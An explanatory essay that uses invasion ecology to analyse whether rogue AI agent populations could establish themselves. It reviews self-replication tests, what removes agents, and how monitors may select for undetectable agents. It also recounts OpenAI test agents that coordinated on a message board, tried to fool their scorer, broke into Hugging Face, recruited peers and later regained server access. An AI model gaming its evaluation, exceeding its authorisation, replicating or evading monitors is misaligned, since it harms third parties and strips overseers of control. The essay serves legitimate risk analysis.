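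*Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants* (Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues, 2024) compared leaf damage on 2,752 plant species in 15 European botanical gardens. Introduced species that had not established outside gardens had less damage than natives, while those that had established had about as much as natives. A direct comparison of the two introduced groups found no clear difference, so it is uncertain whether they really differ. If they do, established plants may have accumulated enemies because they are more common, or low damage may never have helped plants to establish.

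A population can also escape its enemies again by moving. In Australia, a lung parasite of cane toads lags behind the toads as they spread, so those at the front are free of it for a while. The Asian tiger mosquito likewise has fewer gut parasites when it invades new sites, which gives it an advantage over a native mosquito. An observer at the edge of an invasion might conclude that nothing limits the species, although its enemies are already attacking it in places it reached a few years earlier.

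Population size is another reason enemies may arrive late. In a simple model of disease, a parasite spreads only if each infected host infects more than one other on average. If that average is 0.02 times the number of hosts, each case in a population of 30 leads to 0.6 new infections, and the parasite dies out. In a population of 200, each case leads to four new infections, and the parasite spreads quickly. A small population may therefore be free of a parasite only because it is small, and may lose this protection as it grows.

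### The collapse of the crazy ants

The tawny crazy ant, a South American species, is an example of what can happen when a parasite takes hold in a dense population. According to *Isolation and characterization of Nylanderia fulva virus 1*, the ant reached the area around Houston, Texas, in about 2002 and has since spread through the south-eastern United States. In places it has outnumbered all other ants by more than a hundred to one. Where it is abundant, it displaces most larger ants, including the fire ant, which is also invasive, and reduces the number and variety of other insects. Insecticides have not brought it under control.

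The tawny crazy ant's way of life helps it reach large numbers. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* describes dense networks of nests whose workers move freely between them without fighting. Queens start new nests within walking distance of the old one, with workers to help them. This arrangement probably also lets disease spread easily between nests.

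Biologists noticed that some populations declined after several years even where nobody had tried to control them. *Insecticides for Suppression of Nylanderia fulva* reports these declines but gives no cause, because nobody had yet found one. Biologists had already found a possible cause in ants in the United States, a single-celled parasite related to fungi called *Myrmecomorba nylanderiae*. *A Review of the Tawny Crazy Ant, Nylanderia fulva* lists it among the natural enemies that might help to control the ants.

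In 2022 Edward LeBrun and colleagues reported that ant populations infected with the parasite collapsed, including populations they had infected deliberately. The deliberate infections are the strongest evidence that the parasite caused the declines. In a natural decline, the ants might have run out of food first and become easier to infect as a result. Because the researchers chose where to introduce the parasite, that explanation is much less likely.

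This is strong evidence that an enemy can end a boom, but weaker evidence that the lack of one began it. Testing the second claim would require finding out whether the parasite or other enemies limit the ant in South America. The collapse also came only after years of severe damage to other species, so expecting enemies to arrive eventually is not a reason to leave a growing population alone.

### A test for any population

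Three questions bring this evidence to bear on a particular population.

1. What limited it before? The best evidence is an experiment or an accident in which a suspected limit disappeared at home and numbers rose. If there is none, the next best is a measured death toll, together with a reason to think that the victims would otherwise have survived and bred. A list of known enemies is the weakest evidence.

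2. Did that limit stay behind? The judge should compare the new place with the founders' own source, not with the whole region the species came from. It is also worth checking whether something local has a similar effect, because losing one predator and meeting another may leave the death toll unchanged.

3. What happens to growth when the limit is removed or restored? Removing it at home should make the population grow more like the one abroad. Restoring it abroad should make growth fall back towards the rate at home. If neither happens, the missing limit is not the main cause.

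The answer to the third question can also give a rough forecast. Suppose a species holds steady at home and grows by 18 per cent a year in a new place. Suppose also that keeping out its main predator in an experiment at home raised its growth to 12 per cent a year. If the predator later reaches the new place and has the same effect there, the growth factor should fall from 1.18 to about 1.18/1.12, or 1.05. The population would still grow by about 5 per cent a year, even though enemy release was the largest single cause of its success.

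The forecast also depends on whether enemies arrive in time. A population growing by 17.5 per cent a year doubles about every 4.3 years, so in 180 years it would double about 40 times, far more than any place has room for. Rabbits covered most of their Australian range in 50 years. If enemies take centuries to catch up, as the number of plant-feeders on European plants suggests they may, the judge should treat the release from enemies as permanent for practical purposes.

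For a small founding group, the type of enemy also matters. A predator that lives mostly on other prey might take ten birds a year whatever the size of the flock, which is half of a flock of 20 but only 0.5 per cent of a flock of 2,000. Leaving such a predator behind helps most at the start, and can remove a critical population size below which the group would have died out. A specialist parasite that needs many hosts has little effect on a small group, so the judge can learn almost nothing from its absence until the group is larger. The judge should therefore ask the three questions again as the population grows, whether it consists of ants or of agents whose operators act as the enemy.

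## Measuring additions and losses in a population of agents

Operators limit the number of deviant agents much as predators and diseases limit a species. Testing for something like enemy release therefore requires measuring how fast a group adds members and how fast it loses them. Researchers have partly measured how fast groups add members by telling agents to copy themselves and counting the successes. There are fewer figures for losses, and most come from single cases.

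### What a success rate means for growth

In a replication test, testers ask an agent to set up another working copy of a model, often on a different machine, and record how often it succeeds. This success rate corresponds to s in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Whether a population would grow also depends on how many attempts a member makes before the group loses it. If each success adds one member, a member has to make 1/s attempts on average to replace itself, which is about 17 at a success rate of 6 per cent, three at 33 per cent and 1.2 at 81 per cent. Agents that usually fail can therefore still multiply if they run for long enough, but even a high success rate won't sustain a population whose members are usually stopped before their first attempt.

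Equivalently, the population grows only if members last longer on average (L days) than they take to add another member (T days). In the simplest founding-group formula, q is T/L. If T is four days, a group whose members last three days on average will die out. If they last eight days, q is 0.5 and a single founder has an even chance of establishing a population. Replication tests can at best measure T, not L, which depends on everything that removes agents.

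### Replication tests so far

The early tests were easy. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes one at Fudan University in China, in which researchers told two open-weight models to copy themselves and gave them the tools to do it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the models. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate working copy 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's 90 per cent.

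In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a more demanding baseline, RepliBench, which splits replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, starting copies, and keeping them running. The Institute tested five models on its 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This standard is lenient, because an agent that succeeds on only 7 per cent of tries meets it. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that ran reliably. The Institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving rapidly.

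Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then combined several of these steps in one task. Its *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to take control of another machine and start a working copy of a model there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, within 12 months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's.

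Open-weight models did worse, and their largest drop came when they handed the copying to a helper agent. They gained control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, but the helper found the model's files in only about 40 per cent of those, or 26 per cent of all runs. One smaller model gained control in 36 per cent of its 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its true success rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, and at that rate a member would need only nine attempts on average to replace itself.

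These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This is correct for a group that has already turned deviant, because its members are willing to do the task. An estimate of how often such groups form should include the refusals in the total.

The test conditions also favoured the agents. Live in the Future lists them: Palisade told the agents to replicate, the target machines had unrepaired flaws and suitable hardware, and no human reviewed what the agents did. If only one in 200 of the machines an agent tried were like those in the test, and the agent always failed on the rest, its success rate would fall from 81 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and it would need about 250 attempts to replace itself instead of 1.2.

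One version of Palisade's test measured something closer to population growth, because each new copy started the next attempt itself. If every copy made exactly one attempt and 81 per cent succeeded, a chain would produce about four copies on average before ending. A population can keep going only if its copies make several attempts each.

### Copies on household devices

Suitable hardware can be cheap. In the Anthropic research post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could run on the kind of cheap device that people leave connected to the internet at home. A small model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

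The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the other two main experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day, so a single step that needed 3,000 tokens would take more than two hours.

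The other experiment used a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, completed the full copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test did so. Zhou and Freeman call this result an upper bound on success in the real world, because the imitation devices did not require a login. With only five trials, the true success rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

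The devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the copies on the devices from making more. The population in the experiment therefore had a central point, although Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would not have one.

Their warning is therefore about smaller models that could direct their own copying. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when they have to do all of them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think such a replicator might be slow, taking days to double its population. If each member took, say, four days to add another, a defender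 who removed the average member within three days would shrink the population.

### What the sceptics dispute

Several security experts thought Anthropic had overstated the danger. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs was no security crisis. He called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", as Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, went further, writing that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed.

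Michael Bailey, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, gives the most specific criticism in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He points out that the network was an imitation and that the devices were trivial to get into. He also objects to the word "self-replicating", because a model split across devices does not copy itself whole onto each one the way a worm does.

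Bailey expects a real attack to put on each device a small coordinating tool that would take its instructions from elsewhere. A device that only follows instructions does not count as a member of the population, because no agent runs on it. A network of 10,000 such devices might contain only three agents, and a defender has to find those three.

The sceptics disagree less about the future. Bailey thinks self-replicating models are real and that we will see them, though perhaps in another form. He expects them mainly to lower attackers' costs. Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, needed human work for every new type of device. An AI model might do that work instead. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have said the time to worry was the summer of 2027, about half a year later than Anthropic's estimate. Jessica Ji of Georgetown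 University said nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

### What removes agents, and whether it still does outside

Inside an operator's systems, agents stop when their budget or session runs out, when somebody withdraws their access or shuts them down, or when a monitor catches them. Other agents may also refuse to help or join them. The cause that removes the most members matters most, as with the enemies of a species.

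Suppose a company's systems hold 100 deviant agents, and in one day 60 stop because their sessions end, five lose access to their model and a monitor catches one. If the group learned to avoid the monitor, it would still lose 65 members a day. If it instead found somewhere to run without a time limit, it would lose only six, so a group that adds ten members a day would grow rather than shrink. Anyone judging whether the group will spread should therefore find out what usually ends a run before assessing how well the agents hide.

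Budgets still matter outside, because somebody has to pay for computing power. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền* reports one user's test, which nobody appears to have verified. The user left a Gemini 4 Neon agent on an isolated virtual computer with a letter saying its owner had died. The agent entered online competitions, two of which paid it about $3 each. Its funds came to about $5.50, and some of its backup services stopped when a cloud account had a billing problem. Agents on hijacked devices would have no bill to pay, but if they ran as slowly as the 15 TV boxes, they would get little work done.

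A developer that keeps its model's weights private can close the account of a group that uses the model over the internet, wherever the group stores its files. The Gemini agent's standby copy still relied on a model provider in this way. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that is already on a group's own machines, so such a group cannot be lost because a provider cuts off its access.

Shutdown no longer depends on one operator but on many people, who may not know they are causing it. Someone can remove part of an agent just by unplugging a TV box. Suppose an agent needs all 15 of its boxes and each has a 2 per cent chance of going offline on a given day. The chance that all 15 stay on that day is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent, so the agent lasts about four days on average unless it replaces the missing boxes. That is no longer than the number of days Zhou and Freeman think such a population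 might take to double.

Detection removes an agent only if it happens before the run ends. Anthropic found the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in August, in its own records, so detection did nothing to limit that agent. Elsewhere, the chance of detection depends on where the agent is. One security expert told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would look suspicious. That is a good argument about the largest models, but a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 30 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and few people monitor the traffic of household devices such as smart ovens.

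Refusal by other agents is the only cause of loss that could affect a group wherever it goes, because it comes from the agents the group meets. According to the user who ran the Gemini test, three other models declined to carry on independently in a similar situation. Refusal mostly prevents additions, since an agent that refuses does not join. It can also cause losses by depriving a group of help it needs, and an economist has simulated that case.

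### A simulation of agents that refuse to trade

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies what happens when agents can refuse to deal with selfish ones and no human intervenes. In the simulation, a language model runs 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each round pairs a barley farm with a hops farm. If both accept the trade, they make beer, and each then decides how much to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms are replaced every round, and farms that invested more are more likely to win the vacant places, so a farm that sends beer to humans leaves fewer successors.

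Each farm follows a short written constitution that its trading partner can read and its successors inherit. After every round the model revises each constitution, and about a quarter of the farms also have one principle rewritten from scratch. Chassang gave all 100 farms the same constitution at the start and compared four versions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

- Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
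- Altruistic enforcers also refuse partners who do not commit to returning at least 40 per cent.
- Norm enforcers also refuse partners who are not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers apply these restrictions in full only while the average share returned is above 40 per cent. They also return less when their partner does not commit to sharing.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans | Trades completed | Units of beer sent to humans |
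|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 99% | 2,371 |
| Altruistic enforcer | 22% | 92% | 3,412 |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 76% | 3,472 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 77% | 4,334 |

Chassang calls the percentages in the second column the alignment share. They measure the share of beer sent to humans, so 33 per cent does not mean that a third of the agents stayed aligned. They are also averages over a period in which sharing fell, both without enforcement and under all three enforcement rules. By the last 20 rounds, the altruists, altruistic enforcers and norm enforcers sent about 6 per cent of their beer to humans. The pragmatic farms' share also fell, but it stayed above that of the other two kinds of enforcer throughout.

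The stricter norm enforcers turned down so many trades that they produced less beer, and humans did not receive significantly more from them than from the simpler enforcers.

### Why refusal works only up to a point

A simplified version of the model explains the decline. Let u be the fraction of farms that are selfish, and let s be the share that enforcers send to humans. Enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, so a selfish farm makes beer only when it meets another selfish one, which happens with probability u. It invests everything, so its growth is proportional to u. An enforcer makes beer with probability 1 − u and keeps a fraction 1 − s, so its growth is proportional to (1 − s)(1 − u). Selfish farms grow faster when

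u > (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If enforcers send half their beer to humans, the threshold is one third. Refusal thus gives the selfish farms a strong Allee effect. They will die out among enforcers when there are only a few of them, but will take over once they make up more than a third of the population. The threshold is below one half because only the enforcers give beer away.

Chance makes matters worse in a small population that keeps producing new selfish farms. With ten farms replaced one at a time, a single selfish farm among nine enforcers has a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over, 512 times the chance of a single enforcer among nine selfish farms (about 0.005 per cent). If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population will spend about 99.8 per cent of its time entirely selfish.

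The pragmatic rule is meant to remove this disadvantage. In Chassang's theory, pragmatic farms that send up to half their beer to humans begin sharing only when they make up at least two thirds of the population, so that their generosity never lets selfish farms outgrow them. The theory predicts that they will persist at least half the time when mutations are rare. In the simulation, the pragmatic farms still declined. Chassang suspects that mutations are more likely to weaken a principle than to restore it, because there are many more ways to weaken one. A run that gave vacant farms to random winners would show how much of the decline came from the rewriting alone.

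The simulation is a reason to expect refusal to work best while a deviant group is small, but this result depends on conditions that may not hold outside an operator's systems. The farms can read each other's constitutions, whereas real agents would have to judge a stranger by its behaviour. No farm can make beer alone, but a group that has its own computing power and needs nothing from other agents loses little when they refuse.

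### The dispute over evolvable AI

Losses may also change the agents that survive them. Chassang compares weak safeguards to low doses of antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. An agent that repeatedly encounters weak safeguards can learn to get round them, and other agents can pick up the method from its files.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a broader version of this argument in 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish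 replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

They argue that imperfect control selects for agents that evade it. Suppose that ten agents in a population of 1,000 have a trait that hides them from a monitor. Each round, the monitor removes 90 per cent of the agents without the trait and none of those with it, and then new agents bring the population back to 1,000. The outcome depends on where the new agents come from. The table gives the share of agents with the trait, assuming that it appears in 1 per cent of fresh copies of the original model.

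| Source of new agents | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors copy themselves | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| The operator starts fresh copies of the original model | 1% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| The operator does the same and also restarts the survivors | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the agents that survive monitoring are the ones that get copied, then within three rounds a monitor that catches 90 per cent of ordinary agents leaves a population made up almost entirely of agents it can't detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about this situation, so they want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They add that AI could evolve much faster than organisms, because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution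 of AI* compares this to bacteria that copy resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of gaining resistance through mutation.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has replied, in effect, that we live in the lower rows of the table. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he argues that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on what is selected for and who controls reproduction. People still decide which systems to copy, and they tend to favour useful and obedient ones, as they did when they domesticated animals. Boudry had developed this view earlier with the philosopher Simon Friederich. He recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary, with a short reply from the original authors.

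The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk. They disagree about how secure that control is today, and about whether breeding for ability is like breeding for docility. Farmers can breed cattle to be calmer, but developers who select for more capable agents may also be selecting for the ability to get round controls.

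### Evidence that would favour each side

The newest replication result fits Boudry's account. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), each model can write out a "genome", a program that trains a new model to write out the same program. The genome contains instructions for learning the offspring's weights, not the weights themselves. The better a model has memorised the text, the more often its copy is exact, so a lineage can in effect change its own mutation rate. If 90 per cent of copies were exact, only 35 per cent of lineages would still have an exact copy after ten generations. This is heredity with variation, which evolution needs. But the test environment runs the genome, prompts the model and supplies the computing power, so the researchers still control reproduction.

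One result from Zhou and Freeman's work points the other way. Engadget reports that copies of a model could pass notes to their successors and got better over time at setting a model up to run. Later copies therefore inherited acquired skill without retraining, but people had arranged the experiment and set the task that the notes were about.

Evidence from successive models is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5 did. If the newer models behave equally well when they have no reason to suspect a test, developers are successfully selecting for restraint, and Boudry is right about them. If the models have only become better at recognising tests, keeping those that pass will favour models that hide harmful behaviour, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour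 in ordinary use would help distinguish these cases.

The most useful record of a running population would show who started each new agent and what it inherited. Boudry's case is strong as long as people or their approved software start nearly all agents from vetted models and discard the notes from earlier runs. It weakens if agents start a growing share of new agents themselves, or if notes written by agents that escaped a monitor keep turning up in later runs. The clearest evidence for Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's case would be a monitor that catches fewer agents each round while the underlying model stays the same.

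## Applying the questions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking others without authorisation. The agents left detailed records, so we can ask most of the same questions about them that an ecologist would ask about an introduced species.

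The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The transcripts were so long that AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, had to do most of the reading. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details. The counts are fairly reliable, because the transcripts come from the agents that sent well over 95 per cent of the messages, but the explanations of why agents acted are less certain.

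### From one request for help to 700 attackers

On 7 July OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to write a working attack on a program with a known flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for several days, and intended each to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

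Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could see it. This was the start of the main message board. After three hours 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board.

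The agents soon turned from solving their tasks to fooling the program that would score them. They believed that it would read their transcripts to check how they had found their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have passed with answers they had already worked out. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents hoped to find information about the scorer. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved until early on 11 July, when one of them read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose quickly to more than 90 per cent, and about 700 agents took part in all.

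Most agents found the board by themselves and joined after reading what others were doing, but some received instructions. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. That coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that could end their runs. One recruiter argued that its target had nothing to lose, because it had already spoiled its chance of passing, and could save hundreds of others.

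METR had an AI classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 as having a direct assignment and 21 as helping the other agents. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. Many agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

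METR describes one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face. A second avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but carried on with the rest of the attack. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the other agent complied. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. In Chassang's simulation, refusal worked only while refusers were common, and on this board they were rare from the start.

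At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but it suspects that something outside the group ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The founding group

If the agent that posted the first message on the main board had never done so, another agent would probably have done it before long. The founder was one of tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started in similar circumstances, and many of them were stuck and looking for a way out. Some agents had already set up another board about five hours earlier, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. The group's growth was therefore probably less lucky than it would look if we counted the founding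 group as one agent.

The formula for many rare chances therefore fits better here than the one for a founding group. If 20,000 agents were running and each had a one in 5,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one would is about 98 per cent. By contrast, the agents in Anthropic's incidents each worked alone and had no other agents to contact.

The number of members is also uncertain, because some agents used the board only to look for proper solutions to their tasks. These agents broke the rule against working together but did not try to cheat the scorer, so they may not count as members. The group therefore had between 700 and 1,200 members over the whole period, and fewer at any one time.

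### Whether numbers helped

Being numerous clearly helped the agents do some things. Many of them experimented with the scoring program, which runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and stopped. A lone agent could learn nothing from such an experiment, but a member of the group could arrange for the result to reach the others after its own run had ended. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would not have reached alone.

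The group's size also caused problems. The list of messages became so long that agents set up separate mailboxes. Some agents overwrote each other's work, and after one accidentally posted under another's name, others began to sign their messages cryptographically. By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. METR could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

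None of this shows that the group had a critical size. In Crawley and Tanaka's threshold model, a larger group is better at adding members. But OpenAI started these agents, and a newcomer only had to find the board and read it to join. Size may have mattered for the attack, because hundreds of agents had more chances to find a weakness. But single agents made the main breakthroughs and the others copied them, so a much smaller group might also have succeeded, though later.

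### Which limits were missing

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests to measure what the models could do. The barrier meant to keep the agents apart failed. People could also have stopped the earlier activity that led up to the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

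Every agent still had a limited computing budget, and its run ended when it used up that budget or submitted an answer. The group's aim increased the loss of agents, because an agent had to submit its work to get a passing score. The agents did not need to keep running after that to achieve their aim, and some gave up their own runs to help the rest.

OpenAI later ran tests that resemble putting a species' enemies back. In early tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These results suggest that the missing limits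 mattered a great deal, but they are OpenAI's preliminary findings about its own safeguards, and they measure how agents act rather than whether a group forms.

The missing limits may not be the only cause, because the internal model had also learned habits that suited it to the board. In one training run that contributed to the model, the rate at which agents improperly shared significant information with each other rose sharply as training went on. The same limits were missing for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it supplied only about 5 per cent of the attackers. This could mean that the internal model was better suited to such a group, as Austin's partly wild rabbits may have been to Australia, or that OpenAI ran far fewer copies of Sol. We can't tell which without knowing how many agents were launched on each model.

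### Recruitment from a pool and growth by reproduction

The main difference from a species is that the group's existing members did not produce its new ones. Neither report describes an agent copying its model or starting a new agent for the group. OpenAI started the agents, and a way of acting spread among them through the text they read.

Suppose that there are K agents that could join and that M of them already have. If a member that meets only newcomers recruits c agents an hour, the additions in an hour are about

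cM(1 − M/K).

The last factor is the share of the pool that has not yet joined, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A group that reproduces has no such factor until it runs short of computing power. The table compares two groups of ten agents that both start by doubling every hour. One recruits from a pool of 1,000, and the other reproduces.

| Hours | Members if they reproduce | Members if they recruit |
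|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 |
| 6 | 640 | 393 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 838 |
| 12 | 40,960 | 976 |

In the first few hours, an observer could hardly tell the two apart by counting members, and would have to find out who started the new ones.

The early figures from the board fit recruitment from a limited pool. It gained 53 posting agents in the first three hours and 23 in the next three, or 43 per cent as many. If the number of new agents had kept falling by the same proportion every three hours, the total would have levelled off at about 94, though two figures are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The total reached 1,200 largely because OpenAI kept launching agents, which refilled the pool, and perhaps also because more of the agents already running got stuck and went looking for help.

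The group can be no larger than the pool of agents that might join it, which the operator refills by launching new ones. If 300 potential members start each day and each runs for three days, the group can't exceed about 900 members, however persuasive its messages are. If the operator stops launching agents, the last members are gone within three days.

In one respect, recruitment by text is harder to stop than reproduction, because an agent's messages can recruit others after its run has ended, much as seeds in the soil can sprout after the parent plant has died. For a message board, the lifetime in the founding-group formula is therefore how long the messages last, rather than how long the members run. If the messages are on a public site, they can also recruit other operators' agents. METR notes reports of similar improvised boards among other companies' agents, although agents can arrive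 at the same idea separately.

### Whether the population sustained itself

Agents had used a message board before the July one. According to OpenAI, an agent in training left a request for a missing file on 12 May, and the next day other agents found such notes and began exchanging messages. That board grew until early July, when heavy use made the server unavailable. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased every message. New boards appeared on 8 July, less than a day after the earliest run in METR's records began.

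No message survived to link the May board to the July ones, but training may have linked them. OpenAI trained the internal model while the first board was active, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned a general readiness to use such channels. This is an inference from the timing and from OpenAI's review of the training, because nobody has compared the model with a version trained without the board. The model's agents seem to have had no memory of the earlier board, since they reacted to the new one with surprise. The July group therefore counts as a new introduction.

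After 12 July, by contrast, there was direct contact. The coordinators had gone, but their messages remained. METR found that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents on a different internal model recovered files that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these files to regain administrator control of a server, and then gained control of a connected group of OpenAI's machines.

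Dwarkesh Patel's description of successive AI civilisations fits the break in early July fairly well, but the groups after 12 July partly continued the one before. Stuart Russell said that the attackers had come back, and he may have meant the events of 19 July. The agents that took control then were new ones using what others had left, and OpenAI began to remove their access within about a day.

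The group did not replace its own losses. It lasted about 12 days from 8 July, and some of its members ran for several days, so there was time for only a few rounds of replacement. OpenAI supplied the new agents in every round. On 20 July it stopped the test, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It reported that all runs on that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Like the budgerigars on Tresco, the group depended on a supply that somebody else controlled, although cutting it off completely took nine days.

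### Traces on other websites

In September 2026 independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective reported traces of AI agents on public websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, describes activity on at least 12 sites besides a German wiki that the collective had already identified. The researchers attribute the activity to OpenAI's agents, but they think these were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed them to use the web.

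Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and left links there to help each other with tasks. They exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The researchers also found traces of activity from before and after the period their first report had covered.

Messages on a dozen sites over several months are weak evidence of an established population. A message on a wiki shows only that an agent wrote there, while the agent itself ran somewhere else, probably on its operator's machines. The dates add little, because thirty edits over three months is only one every three days. Separate agents with similar tasks could produce that many without any of them staying active for long, like the short-lived spongy moth colonies in Washington State.

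The links on the chemistry wiki are the best evidence of some continuity, because one agent left them for others. If later agents followed links from agents that had already stopped, the habit was passing from one group to the next through text, as it did on OpenAI's server after 12 July. That would not show who started the agents. To show establishment, researchers would need to find agents that kept running after their operator had ended the tasks that created them, or agents that others in the group had started after that point. Traces on a website rarely contain this information, but the operator's records should.

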